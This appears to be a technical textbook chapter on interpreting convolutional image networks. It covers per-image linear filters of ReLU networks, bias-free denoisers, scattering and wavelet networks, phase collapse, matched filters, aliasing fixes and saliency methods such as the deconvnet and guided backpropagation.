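Consider a network that turns one image into another, and leave out its biases for now, so that the output is $u=S f$, where $f$ is the input image and $S$ is its matrix. The column of $S$ for a pixel shows where that pixel's value goes, and Wang and colleagues call it the source echo. The row for an output pixel shows which input pixels its value came from, and they call it the drain echo. If $e_i$ is an image with a 1 at pixel $i$ and zeros elsewhere, these are

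$$\text{source echo}=S\,e_i,\qquad \text{drain echo}=S^{\top}e_i$$

where $S^{\top}$ is $S$ with its rows and columns exchanged.

The source echo differs from the impulse tests in the previous section, where the impulse itself set the switches. Here the real image sets them. The algorithm runs the image and the impulse through the network together, and in each layer it

1. applies the convolution to both,
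2. checks where the results for the image are positive,
3. sets all other positions to zero in both.

In the three-pixel network, the image (1, 3, 2) has differences 2 and −1, so only the first switch is on. An impulse at the first pixel, (1, 0, 0), has differences −1 and 0. With the image's switch settings kept, the −1 passes through and the echo is −1, the first weight of the filter (−1, 1, 0). If the impulse were the network's only input, the ReLU would remove the −1 and the output would be 0.

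To compute a drain echo, the algorithm goes through the layers in reverse, using transposed convolutions and the same switches. Neither the forward nor the reverse pass requires building the full matrix.

Wang and colleagues applied this to DnCNN, a denoising network from 2017. DnCNN predicts the noise in an image and then subtracts it, so if $P$ is the matrix that predicts the noise, $S=I-P$. It also has biases and batch normalisation, a step that rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts once training is over. To include these additions, Wang and colleagues append a 1 to the list of pixel values:

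$$\begin{pmatrix}K&b\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}Kx+b\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives $u=(I-P)f-d$, where $d$ collects all the additive terms. In practice, the image first runs through the full network to set the switches. The impulses then run through the network with the additions removed. A separate run gives $-d$, an image called the "bias echo".

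*A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) had already described almost the same procedure, but Wang and colleagues do not cite it. In both procedures, test images pass through the network alongside the real one, with the switches held in place. An impulse gives a column, a blank image gives the offset, and backpropagation gives a row.

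Wang and colleagues also extend the method to networks without on-off switches, including Transformers, but the choice of matrix is less clear there. Suppose a layer squares its input. For the input 3, we could describe it as multiplication by 3, or as multiplication by its slope, 6, with an offset of −9. Both give 9. If the input rises to 3.1, the true output is 9.61, while the first description gives 9.3 and the second gives 9.6. For differentiable networks, Wang and colleagues take $S$ to be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives, which corresponds to the second description. With ReLUs, the two descriptions agree except exactly where a switch flips.

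### The denoising test

Wang and colleagues compared DnCNN with the bilateral filter, an older method designed by hand. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average, in which the weight of pixel $j$ in the new value of pixel $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(f_i-f_j)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

where $p$ is a pixel's position and $f$ its brightness. Pixels count for more if they are nearby and similarly bright, so the filter can smooth noise without blurring edges.

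The test image was 32×32 pixels with two brightness levels, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. The mean squared error was 2.08 for DnCNN and 15.46 for the bilateral filter, whose two widths Wang and colleagues had tuned to minimise this error. The source echoes looked similar. Both methods spread a pixel's value mainly to pixels of similar brightness, including some in separate parts of the image, and DnCNN seemed to depend more strongly on brightness.

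Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demonstration on one image. The large difference in error is also not a fair measure of the two methods, because they had trained DnCNN only on two-level images. It could learn that intermediate values are noise, whereas the bilateral filter does not use that information. If the two levels were 0 and 255, as the stated range suggests, rounding each pixel to the nearer level would have removed practically all the noise. The test does show that an echo can reveal a familiar strategy in a trained network, but Wang and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye.

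### Denoisers without biases

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) had analysed DnCNN and three other designs more thoroughly in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*. They first showed that when they trained a denoiser on a limited range of noise levels, its offset $b_x$ stayed small within that range but grew very rapidly at higher levels, where the results were much worse.

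Mohan and colleagues then removed every additive constant from the networks. Multiplying an image by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number, because no switch changes. These networks denoised about as well as the originals within the training range and much better outside it. A bias-free DnCNN trained on noise levels up to 10 still worked well at 90. The researchers note that this result shows that biases prevent such generalisation, but does not fully explain how the bias-free networks achieve it.

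Without an offset, each output pixel is exactly a weighted sum of the input pixels, with weights given by a row of $A_x$. Mohan and colleagues displayed these rows as images. The weights spread over a wide neighbourhood in smooth areas but stayed on one side of an edge when near one. With more noise, they spread further but still followed the edges. The weights in each row summed to one, so the network was computing a local average, although some weights were negative.

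To study the whole matrix, they used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

$$A_x=\sum_i s_i\,U_i\,V_i^{\top}$$

The matrix measures how much of each pattern $V_i$ the input contains, multiplies that by the singular value $s_i$, and adds that much of the pattern $U_i$ to the output. Most of the singular values were close to zero. For the others, $U_i$ and $V_i$ were nearly the same and resembled features of the photograph. So the network kept a small set of patterns suited to the image and discarded the rest, which were mostly noise.

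The sum $d=\sum_i s_i^2$ measures roughly how many patterns survive. It was far below the 1,600 possible for a patch of 40×40 pixels, and it fell approximately in proportion to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. If the clean image passes through almost unchanged, the remaining error comes from noise in the surviving patterns:

$$\text{error}\approx\sigma^2 d\propto\sigma$$

Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the noise variance, but the network keeps half as many patterns, so the squared error only doubles. With a fixed set of patterns, a denoiser's squared error would quadruple. The measured performance followed the predicted trend. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance of two pictures, although the calculation ignores the noise's effect on the switches, and therefore on the matrix.

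Researchers still use this approach. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) wraps SwinIR, a Transformer, so that its rows also become exact local filters. When trained at a noise level of 25 and tested at 5, the unmodified SwinIR had diffuse filters and smoothed the image too much, while the wrapped version's filters followed the edges.

*JaRS* (2026) sums each row to measure how an output pixel responds when the whole input gets uniformly brighter. It uses these sums to find regions that diffusion models, which generate images by repeated denoising, have copied from their training data.

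### When most of the score is in the offset

Describing the network as a linear filter for each image is less helpful for classifiers. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues expected the row for the correct class to look like the object in the photograph, as the idea of a template suggests, but it did not. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the offset contributed most of the score, averaging 78.5% for AlexNet, 85.5% for VGG-19 and 95.0% for DenseNet-161. The offset for a class is a single number, so on its own it does not show which pixels mattered.

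These percentages depend partly on which pixel value counts as zero. For any fixed image $c$,

$$A_x x+b_x=A_x(x-c)+(b_x+A_x c)$$

so subtracting $c$ from every input, a common preparation step, moves part of the score from one term to the other without changing the network's answers. The offset also depends on the image through the switches, so a large offset does not mean that the network ignores the photograph.

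Navarrete Michelini and colleagues divided the offset among the layers. In VGG-19, the largest contributions came from the biases in the first two layers and in the three layers before the fully connected ones. They then traced all the contributions back to the pixels. For a single class, the resulting picture looked random, with positive values next to negative ones. But when they assigned each pixel to the class it supported most strongly, the pixels for the winning class clustered on the object.

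### What sets the switches

The matrix and offset reproduce the network's output for one image exactly, but the matrix is very large. VGG16 takes in 150,528 numbers and gives 1,000 scores, so its matrix for one photograph has about 150 million entries, more than the network's 138 million parameters. The matrix also changes from one photograph to the next. Mohan and colleagues call their own interpretations "very local" because even small changes to an image flip some of the switches.

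The matrix also takes the switch settings as given. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested how much of what a network learns is in those settings. They used two copies of a network, one to set the switches and the other to compute the answer using those switches and its own weights. They took the first copy from a trained network and froze it, then trained the second from random weights. For comparison, they repeated this with a first copy that had never been trained. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 for two small convolutional designs, one of which averages each channel over all positions before its final layers:

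| Design and training method | Switches from random network | Switches from trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| With averaging, Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| With averaging, gradient descent | 67.4% | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| Without averaging, Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| Without averaging, gradient descent | 58.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% |

(Adam is a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight.)

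Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the useful information is in the switches. The first row supports this, because the learned switches close 95% of the gap between random switches and an ordinary network, but in the last row they close only about half. In the design with averaging, switches taken after 10 passes through the training data gave 72%, and later ones did steadily better, reaching 79.4%.

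However, the frozen copy has to calculate the switches from its trained weights for every new image, so they are not a separate store of information. The experiment shows that training can replace the weights along the open paths, but not what makes a path open. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite earlier work which found that images of the same class tend to turn on similar sets of switches. The settings therefore help tell classes apart, but the matrix does not show what the channels behind each switch respond to.

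## Wavelet networks as a model of trained ones

The matrix and offset of a ReLU network are exact, but they hold only for images with the same switch settings. Stéphane Mallat and others have looked for results that hold for all images by building a different network from fixed filters whose effect they can prove. They then compare its accuracy with that of a trained network. If the fixed network is less accurate, they train one more part of it and measure how much the difference shrinks.

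### How the absolute value preserves fine detail

A wavelet is a kernel whose weights oscillate over a short distance and add up to zero. Stretching and rotating one wavelet gives a family of kernels, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and direction. The smallest ones resemble the Gaussian-derivative kernels discussed earlier.

The response to stripes swings between positive and negative, so averaging it over a neighbourhood gives almost nothing. Taking the absolute value first prevents this. Here is a row of responses that is stronger in the middle:

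```
 response           1 -1  1 -1    3 -3  3 -3    1 -1  1 -1
 average of four         0             0             0

 absolute value     1  1  1  1    3  3  3  3    1  1  1  1
 average of four         1             3             1
```

The averages 1, 3, 1 trace the envelope, the slowly changing strength of the oscillation. A ReLU would also preserve the envelope, but at half the height.

With wider stripes, the absolute value still alternates. A response of 2, 0, −2, 0 becomes 2, 0, 2, 0. Complex wavelets solve this by using two kernels, the second shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, so that its response is 0, 2, 0, −2. If the two responses at a position are $a$ and $b$, the modulus $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is 2 everywhere. The pair also has an angle, called the phase, which depends on the position within the stripe pattern.

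Shifting the image changes the phase and hardly affects the modulus. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, prove that for a shift $\tau$,

$$\max_u\left|x_\tau*\psi-e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau}(x*\psi)\right|\le\sigma\,|\tau|\,\lVert x\rVert$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the shifted image, $\psi$ is a wavelet with an energy of 1, $\xi$ is its main frequency and $\sigma$ is the spread of its frequencies. The factor $e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau}$ changes only the phase. The approximation is good when the shift is much smaller than $1/\sigma$, which is roughly the width of the wavelet.

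An ordinary network can approximate the modulus with four ReLU channels, one for each of the two kernels and one for each of their negatives. Their outputs add up to $|a|+|b|$, which is never less than the modulus and at most 41% more. Guth and colleagues reproduce an earlier finding that AlexNet's first-layer filters can be grouped into pairs suited to this, with each pair approximating two phases of the same wavelet.

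### The scattering transform

Mallat introduced the scattering transform in 2012, and Joan Bruna and Mallat applied it to image recognition in 2013. It filters the image with every wavelet in a family, takes the modulus, and averages the result with a wide Gaussian blur $\phi$. Averaging discards the changes within each envelope, so the transform also treats every envelope as a new image and repeats the procedure:

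$$S_1=|x*\psi_k|*\phi,\qquad S_2=\big||x*\psi_k|*\psi_{k'}\big|*\phi$$

The first set of numbers measures how strongly each kind of stripe is present near a position. The second measures how that strength varies, such as the rise and fall in 1, 3, 1.

Training adjusts only the classifier that receives these numbers. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) used four wavelet sizes, eight directions and, for the first set of channels, four phases with a ReLU. That gives 128 channels in the first set and 384 in the second. Adding the plain average makes 513 channels per colour, or 1,539 for three colours, on a grid of 14×14 positions.

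Mallat proved that this transform changes little when an image is slightly deformed. If the deformation moves the content at position $u$ by $\tau(u)$, a simplified form of the result is

$$\lVert Sx_\tau-Sx\rVert\le C\,\lVert x\rVert\left(2^{-J}\max_u|\tau(u)|+\max_u|\nabla\tau(u)|\right)$$

where $2^J$ is the width of the averaging in pixels and $C$ depends on the wavelets and the number of layers. The first term is the largest displacement relative to the averaging width, so a shift of 2 pixels with 16-pixel averaging contributes 1/8. The second is the largest local stretching. The deformation must be smooth and $|\nabla\tau|$ can be at most 1/2 anywhere. The full theorem adds a term for how abruptly the stretching changes.

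Wavelets are important here because a Fourier transform, which measures each frequency separately over the whole image, lacks this stability. Stretching a pattern of 100 stripes by 1% leaves about 99 in the same space, and a measurement tuned to exactly 100 can miss them. A wavelet for stripes that fine responds to a broad band of frequencies, so its response barely changes.

The theorem limits how far apart two versions of the same image can end up. It does not guarantee that different classes stay apart, since a transform that gave zero for every image would satisfy it. It also assumes fixed wavelets, so it does not apply directly to VGG16.

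Scattering works well when images of the same class differ mainly by deformation, as handwritten digits and textures do. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) describes the first version of scattering as too weak for the more complex objects in the Caltech and CIFAR collections. Adding wavelets that act across directions as well as positions made scattering perform comparably to methods that learn features without labels, but supervised networks were already better on many datasets.

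### Closing the gap on ImageNet

Zarka and colleagues and Guth and colleagues tested how much learning scattering needs to match a trained network on ImageNet:

| Network | Parts set by training | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Linear classifier | 27.0% |
| Scattering | Larger classifier, like AlexNet's | 42.0% |
| Scattering with sparse coding | Channel reduction, one dictionary, larger classifier | 59.2% |
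| AlexNet | Everything | 56.5% |
| Phase-collapse network | Channel mixing in each layer, linear classifier | 64.1% |
| Phase-collapse network with shortcuts | The same | 69.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Everything | 69.8% |

A network can therefore match ResNet-18's accuracy with fixed wavelets in place of all its learned spatial filters, but its accuracy is still well below that of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. Each large gain in the table came from learning how to combine channels.

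### Layers as steps of sparse coding

Zarka and colleagues chose their learned part so that it would have a mathematical meaning. Three ordinary learned layers on top of scattering had already reached 57.0%, but nobody had a mathematical account of what they computed. Zarka and colleagues replaced them with sparse coding, which describes a list of numbers $\beta$ as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary. The patterns are the columns of a matrix $D$, and the code $\alpha$ contains the amount of each. The best code minimises

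$$\tfrac12\lVert D\alpha-\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_m\alpha_m\qquad\text{with every }\alpha_m\ge0$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a code with fewer nonzero entries. One way to find the code is to start from zero and repeat

$$\alpha_{n+1}=\max\left(0,\;\alpha_n+D^{\top}(\beta-D\alpha_n)-\lambda\right)$$

Each step is a matrix multiplication, a bias of $-\lambda$ and a ReLU, which are the ingredients of a network layer.

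Suppose the dictionary has the patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), $\beta$ is (2, 0) and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The first step gives the code (1.5, 0.7), because both patterns overlap with $\beta$. The next step subtracts what the code accounts for, and the second entry falls to zero. By the fifth step, the code has settled at (1.5, 0), so only the first pattern remains.

Vardan Papyan, Yaniv Romano and Michael Elad proposed in 2017 that an ordinary convolutional network does something similar. They interpret each layer as taking the first step in solving a sparse-coding problem, with its output becoming the $\beta$ of the next layer. Theorems then guarantee that the network finds the right patterns if the codes are sparse enough and the patterns do not overlap too much.

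Zarka and colleagues checked a condition of this kind on a dictionary trained for ImageNet. Their convergence theorem requires $s\mu<1/2$, where $s$ is the number of nonzero entries and $\mu$ is the largest overlap between two patterns. The measured value was about 60, or about 120 times the limit. Their version of the procedure, which lowers the threshold from step to step, still reached a relative squared error of 0.02 after 12 steps, compared with 0.45 for the standard method. So the network did compute sparse codes, but the theorem does not explain why.

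About 4% of the code's entries were nonzero. When the classifier received the approximation $D\alpha$ instead of the code, accuracy was still 56.9%, compared with 42.0% for scattering alone. Much of what the approximation discarded therefore did not help to separate the classes.

Zarka and colleagues also learned a separate matrix in place of $D^{\top}$. Accuracy rose to 62.8%, but the layers no longer computed a sparse code, and nobody could explain what they computed instead.

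Zhang and colleagues, whose texture network appeared earlier, distinguish between explaining an architecture and explaining particular weights. The sparse-coding account is the same for any dictionary, so even when the procedure survives training, the account does not show what a given dictionary has learned.

### Phase collapse against thresholding

Guth and colleagues argue that sparsity is not the main reason why convolutional networks classify well. A ReLU with a threshold $b\ge0$ combines two operations:

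$$\max(0,z-b)=\tfrac12\max(0,|z|-b)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\max(0,|z|-b)$$

The first term ignores the sign of $z$. The second is soft thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by $b$, sets the small ones to zero and keeps the signs of the rest. Sparse-coding accounts emphasise thresholding, whereas Guth and colleagues think the loss of the sign matters more. For complex wavelets, the equivalent is losing the phase, which they call phase collapse.

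If one class of pictures has thin stripes and another has wide stripes, all in random positions, the average picture of each class is uniform grey, so a linear classifier cannot separate the classes by their averages. Soft thresholding the filter responses does not help, because positive and negative responses remain equally common and still cancel. The modulus makes every response positive, so the average response differs between the classes.

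To test this, Guth and colleagues built a network in which each layer computes

$$x_{j+1}=|W P_j x_j|$$

where $P_j$ is a learned mixing of channels and $W$ applies fixed wavelets. It has no biases. In one version, a shortcut passes on $WP_jx_j$ alongside its modulus, so the next layer can still use the phase. They then replaced the modulus with soft thresholding, using learned thresholds, and ran a similar comparison in a ResNet-18 with ordinary learned filters and no biases. These are the error rates:

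| Network and task | Sign or phase removed | Soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelets, CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | 36.7% |
| Wavelets with shortcuts, CIFAR-10 | 7.7% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 35.3% | 50.0% |

Without shortcuts, the thresholding network did worse than plain scattering, which has no learned mixing and an error of 27.7%. This result also suggests why the sparse codes of Zarka and colleagues worked. Their codes had to be positive, so the ReLU removed signs as well as small values.

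Removing the sign accounts for most of the class separation, but networks also benefit from keeping some sign information. This is a weaker claim than Guth and colleagues' conclusion that phase collapse is both necessary and sufficient for separating the classes. In the ResNet-18 without biases, an ordinary ReLU had an error of 32.6%, 2.7 points lower than the absolute value, and the original network with biases had 30.2%. On ImageNet, shortcuts that preserve the phase improved the wavelet network by nearly six points. Guth and colleagues suggest that phase helps because it carries information about where things are, and photographs often have the subject in the centre and the sky at the top.

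### The rainbow model of the mixing weights

Because its spatial filters are fixed, such a network learns only how to mix channels. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* whether a statistical description of the mixing weights is enough to rebuild the network. Their rainbow model treats each filter's weights as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. Training determines only the distribution's covariance, a table of how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together.

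A new layer cannot simply use the old covariance, because the redrawn layer before it has its channels in a different arrangement. The procedure therefore goes through the network layer by layer:

1. It estimates the covariance of each layer's weights in a trained network.
2. It draws new weights for the first layer and runs images through them.
3. It finds the rotation that best matches the new channel values to the trained ones, as in the comparison by Guth and Ménard described earlier.
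4. It applies this rotation to the next layer's covariance, draws that layer's weights, and continues.

The weights of layer $j$ are $W_j=G_j\,\hat C_j^{1/2}$, where $\hat C_j$ is the rotated covariance and $G_j$ is a matrix of independent random numbers.

The trained wavelet network had seven hidden layers and reached 92% on CIFAR-10. A redrawn network reached 85% at the largest width tested, and 89% when Guth and colleagues retrained its final classifier. The redrawn network kept none of the individual mixing weights, so most of the accuracy depended on the covariances. Another group had reached 90% with a method that learns no features, which makes the 85% less impressive.

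The covariances are also simple. In a smaller network with 128 channels per layer, about 30 directions carried all the useful information. Principal component analysis of a layer's input, which uses no labels, found much the same directions, especially in the early layers. During training, the weights mainly grew along these directions, one after another, while the filters kept their positions relative to one another. One can recover a good approximation of the random starting weights from the trained ones.

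In such a network, asking what one filter is for would make little sense, since a random replacement would do almost as well. But the model becomes less accurate in narrower networks, and it fails on ImageNet at the widths people use. Guth and colleagues relate this failure to evidence that some channels in ImageNet networks do specialise in recognisable things. The model also relies on fixed wavelets, because a single bell-shaped distribution cannot produce the mix of directions and stripe widths that ordinary networks learn.

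### Are wavelets special?

The accuracy of wavelet networks would be stronger evidence about trained filters if other fixed filters did much worse. The frozen random kernels mentioned earlier suggest that they do not. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) similarly reports that ConvMixers with frozen random filters are only slightly less accurate on ImageNet than fully trained ones at every depth tested. The trained filters also make the network more sensitive to adversarial noise, which consists of small image changes chosen to mislead it.

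Even if a wavelet network matches ResNet-18, this therefore does not show that ResNet-18 works the same way. The comparison between phase collapse and thresholding is better evidence, because its result also holds in a ResNet-18 with learned filters.

More recently, *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) used wavelets to guide training. It keeps the wavelets fixed and starts the channel mixing from values learned on unlabelled images, which ordinary training then adjusts. This fits the finding that many of the important directions can be identified from unlabelled images.

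The texture procedure that Zhang and colleagues build into their starting weights is a scattering transform. They prove that, under a stability condition, an upper bound on the gap between training error and test error is proportional to how far training may move the weights, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images. Keeping the weights close to their interpretable starting point therefore also lowers this bound.

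### Filters as templates

Another idea from signal processing is the matched filter, which is a copy of the pattern it should find. Radar engineers use matched filters to detect a known pulse in noise. They slide a copy of the pulse along the signal, multiply the two point by point at each position, and add up the products. The sum is largest where the copy lines up with the pulse. No other linear filter makes a known pattern stand out more strongly from random noise.

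Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters* that convolutional networks work as matched filters, with the ReLU and max pooling selecting the best match. They tested the idea on handwritten digits with a one-layer network of ten 20×20 kernels, each the average image of one digit. The network chose the digit whose kernel responded most strongly. It was right 57% of the time before training and 90% after. Starting the training from random kernels instead gave 89% accuracy.

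Most of the errors without training involved the digit 8, whose template overlaps with many others. For example, suppose the templates for two three-pixel patterns are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). An image of the first pattern scores 2 with both templates, so the scores do not show which pattern is present. Subtracting half of each template's energy as a bias would fix this, giving 1 for the correct template and 0.5 for the other.

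A matched filter is ideal for detecting a pattern in noise, but a classifier has to tell patterns apart. The best filter for distinguishing two known patterns in the same noise is their difference, here (0, 0, 1), which is not a template of either pattern. Training raised accuracy by 33 points by changing the templates, while starting from templates added only one point over a random start. So templates are a better description of a reasonable first guess than of the trained filters.

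Li and colleagues used only networks with one or two convolutional layers. In a deep network, a 3×3 kernel is too small to hold a picture of an object.

### When a one-pixel shift changes the answer

Scattering blurs each envelope before it discards any positions. Trained networks often skip positions without enough blurring, which makes them sensitive to tiny shifts. For example, a layer with a stride of 2 reduces the row 1, −1, 1, −1 to either 1, 1 or −1, −1, depending on where it starts, so shifting the image by one pixel flips the sign of every value. The stripes also turn into a constant, an effect known in signal processing as aliasing. A stride of 2 avoids aliasing only if the channel contains no patterns that repeat more often than every four pixels.

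In 2018, Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss showed that shifts too small for a person to notice could drastically change the output of VGG16, ResNet50 and a third network. Training on shifted images did not fully remove this sensitivity, because the networks became insensitive to shifts mainly for images like those in the training set.

Richard Zhang proposed a simple remedy in 2019, which is to blur each channel just before skipping positions. For max pooling, this means taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result, and only then keeping every other value. Here is the effect on the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, with a blur that has weights of ¼, ½ and ¼:

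| | Original position | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| With blurring | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

Blurring reduces the largest difference from 1 to 0.25. Zhang also measured a partial improvement in ResNet50, which gave two shifted copies of a photograph the same label about 89% of the time without blurring and about 91% with it. Accuracy rose too, by about one percentage point, although one might expect blurring to destroy useful detail.

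Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić later found a way to keep the answer exactly the same when the image shifts. With a stride of 2 along a row, there are two possible sets of positions to keep, and their method always keeps the one with more energy. In the ordinary max-pooling example, the kept values are 1, 1, 1, 1 whether or not the image has shifted. The guarantee holds when pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. In a real photograph, a shift brings in new content at the border, and padding can also affect the result, as with the lopsided kernels described earlier.

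A network can also avoid the problem by never skipping positions. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) uses fixed scattering wavelets with a stride of 1 for tasks that need an output at every pixel. The network's shortcuts carry the phase forward because these tasks depend on exactly where things are. In preliminary tests on labelling image regions, the benefit of the phase varied with the task.

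## Pictures of what a filter responds to

Many researchers look for images that make a filter respond strongly and then try to say what those images have in common, rather than describing the filter mathematically with wavelets or templates.

The weights of a first-layer filter form a picture of what it responds to, because its three kernels, one per colour channel, together make a small colour image. Among patches with the same energy, the one with the same pattern as the weights gives the largest sum before the ReLU. The weights of a deeper filter don't form a colour image, because its input channels are not colours.

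First-layer pictures can expose faults in a network's design. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus found that AlexNet's first layer had very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that its stride of 4 caused aliasing in the second layer. They reduced the kernels from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride to 2, and the new network was more accurate. First-layer pictures do not always show the usual striped edge detectors. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a network without pooling in which these appeared only in the third layer.

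### Photographs that activate a channel

The simplest method for deeper layers is to run many photographs through the network and keep the patches that give a channel its highest values. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on separating the different meanings a channel can have, starts this way and gives the example of a channel that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Researchers call such a channel polysemantic. Keeping more patches adds weaker responses and may reveal more of the channel's meanings.

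A patch also includes things that do not affect the channel. In one fifth-layer channel, Zeiler and Fergus found that the nine most activating patches seemed to have little in common. To see which parts of each patch mattered, they traced the response back to the pixels with a procedure called a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet:

1. Run the photograph through the network and note which position supplied each maximum in the pooling layers.
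2. In the layer of interest, keep one response and set all the others to zero.
3. Undo any pooling by putting each value back in the position noted earlier.
4. Set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's kernels in reverse, rotated by 180 degrees, to get values for the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the values reach the pixels.

The resulting pictures showed that the puzzling channel responded to grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and combinations of edges and colours in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects such as keyboards in layer 5.

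"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" checked these pictures by sliding a grey square over photographs. When the square covered the region shown in a channel's picture, the channel's activity fell sharply, so the picture at least showed the part of the photograph that the channel responded to. However, a channel's picture does not always explain the network's answer. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to text on the car, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it changed the answer to "tennis ball".

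### Gradient saliency

The grey square has to visit every position, and the network has to run again each time. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, needed only one backward pass. They calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the score $S_c$ for class $c$, and displayed the size of that effect:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{\text{colour}}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij,\text{colour}}}\right|$$

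Here $I$ is the image, and $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column. The derivatives form that class's row of the matrix discussed earlier. The result is a saliency map, which is bright where the score is most sensitive to the pixels.

The maps are noisy but contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues took the brightest 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background, used the colours of both to outline the object, and drew a box around it. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this gave a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner had 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on image labels, without any boxes.

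A derivative describes the effect of small changes, so it may not show a pixel's overall contribution. If a unit's response has levelled off, its derivative is close to zero even when the unit matters a lot. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging each pixel's derivative as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplying that average by the pixel's change in value. Another method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image to make the result less speckled.

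### Three ways back through a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues noticed that the deconvnet performs the same calculation as the gradient except at the ReLUs. The gradient calculation passes a value back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive for the photograph, whereas the deconvnet passes it back only if the value itself is positive. Springenberg and colleagues combined the two conditions in a method called guided backpropagation, which passes a value back only if both hold.

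A row of five pixels can show the difference. Suppose the image is (1, 3, 4, 3, 0), and a layer subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and applies ReLU. A class score is the sum of the four results, weighted by 3, −2, 4 and −1, so these weights are the values that reach the ReLUs on the backward pass.

| Difference | Arriving value | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
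| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each surviving value counts positively for the right-hand pixel of its pair and negatively for the left-hand one. The three pictures are therefore

```
 image         1    3    4    3    0

 gradient     -3    5   -2    0    0
 deconvnet    -3    3   -4    4    0
 guided       -3    3    0    0    0
```

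Only the gradient gives the true effect of a small change in a pixel. Raising the second pixel from 3 to 3.1 raises the score from 4 to 4.5, which is 5 times the change in the pixel. The deconvnet gives its largest positive value to the fourth pixel, although a small change there has no effect on the score. Guided backpropagation gives the cleanest picture, but it leaves out the third pixel, which affects the score.

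Springenberg and colleagues wanted a method that worked without max pooling. Their network had none, so the deconvnet had no recorded positions to use and failed to produce recognisable structure from the higher layers. Guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures of eyes, faces and other details. To compare the methods fairly, they added max pooling to the trained network, which gave the deconvnet the positions it needed. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without max pooling. It also produced cleaner pictures than the deconvnet in a network that had been trained with max pooling from the start.

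### Recovering the photograph

Guided backpropagation became popular for its sharp pictures, but they depend little on the class chosen. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input photograph whichever class one chooses. Because this network is untrained, the picture cannot show anything it has learned.

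The proof starts with a single patch $y$ of the photograph. The method adds up the filters whose ReLUs are on for that patch, each with a positive weight. If the entries of a random filter $w$ are normally distributed with standard deviation $c$, the average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\mathbf 1(w\cdot y>0)\right]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the filter responds and 0 otherwise. Filters that respond to the patch all resemble it slightly. Their other features differ at random and cancel out, so the average has the same pattern as the patch. Putting all the patches back in place gives a version of the photograph. Its contrast is uneven, because the average has the same size for a faint patch as for a strong one.

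The gradient does not recover the photograph in a random network, because it keeps both positive and negative values, which cancel and leave noise. The deconvnet also gives noise in this simple network, because it includes filters that did not respond. With max pooling, the deconvnet starts to recover the photograph too, because the positions noted during pooling mostly belong to filters that did respond.

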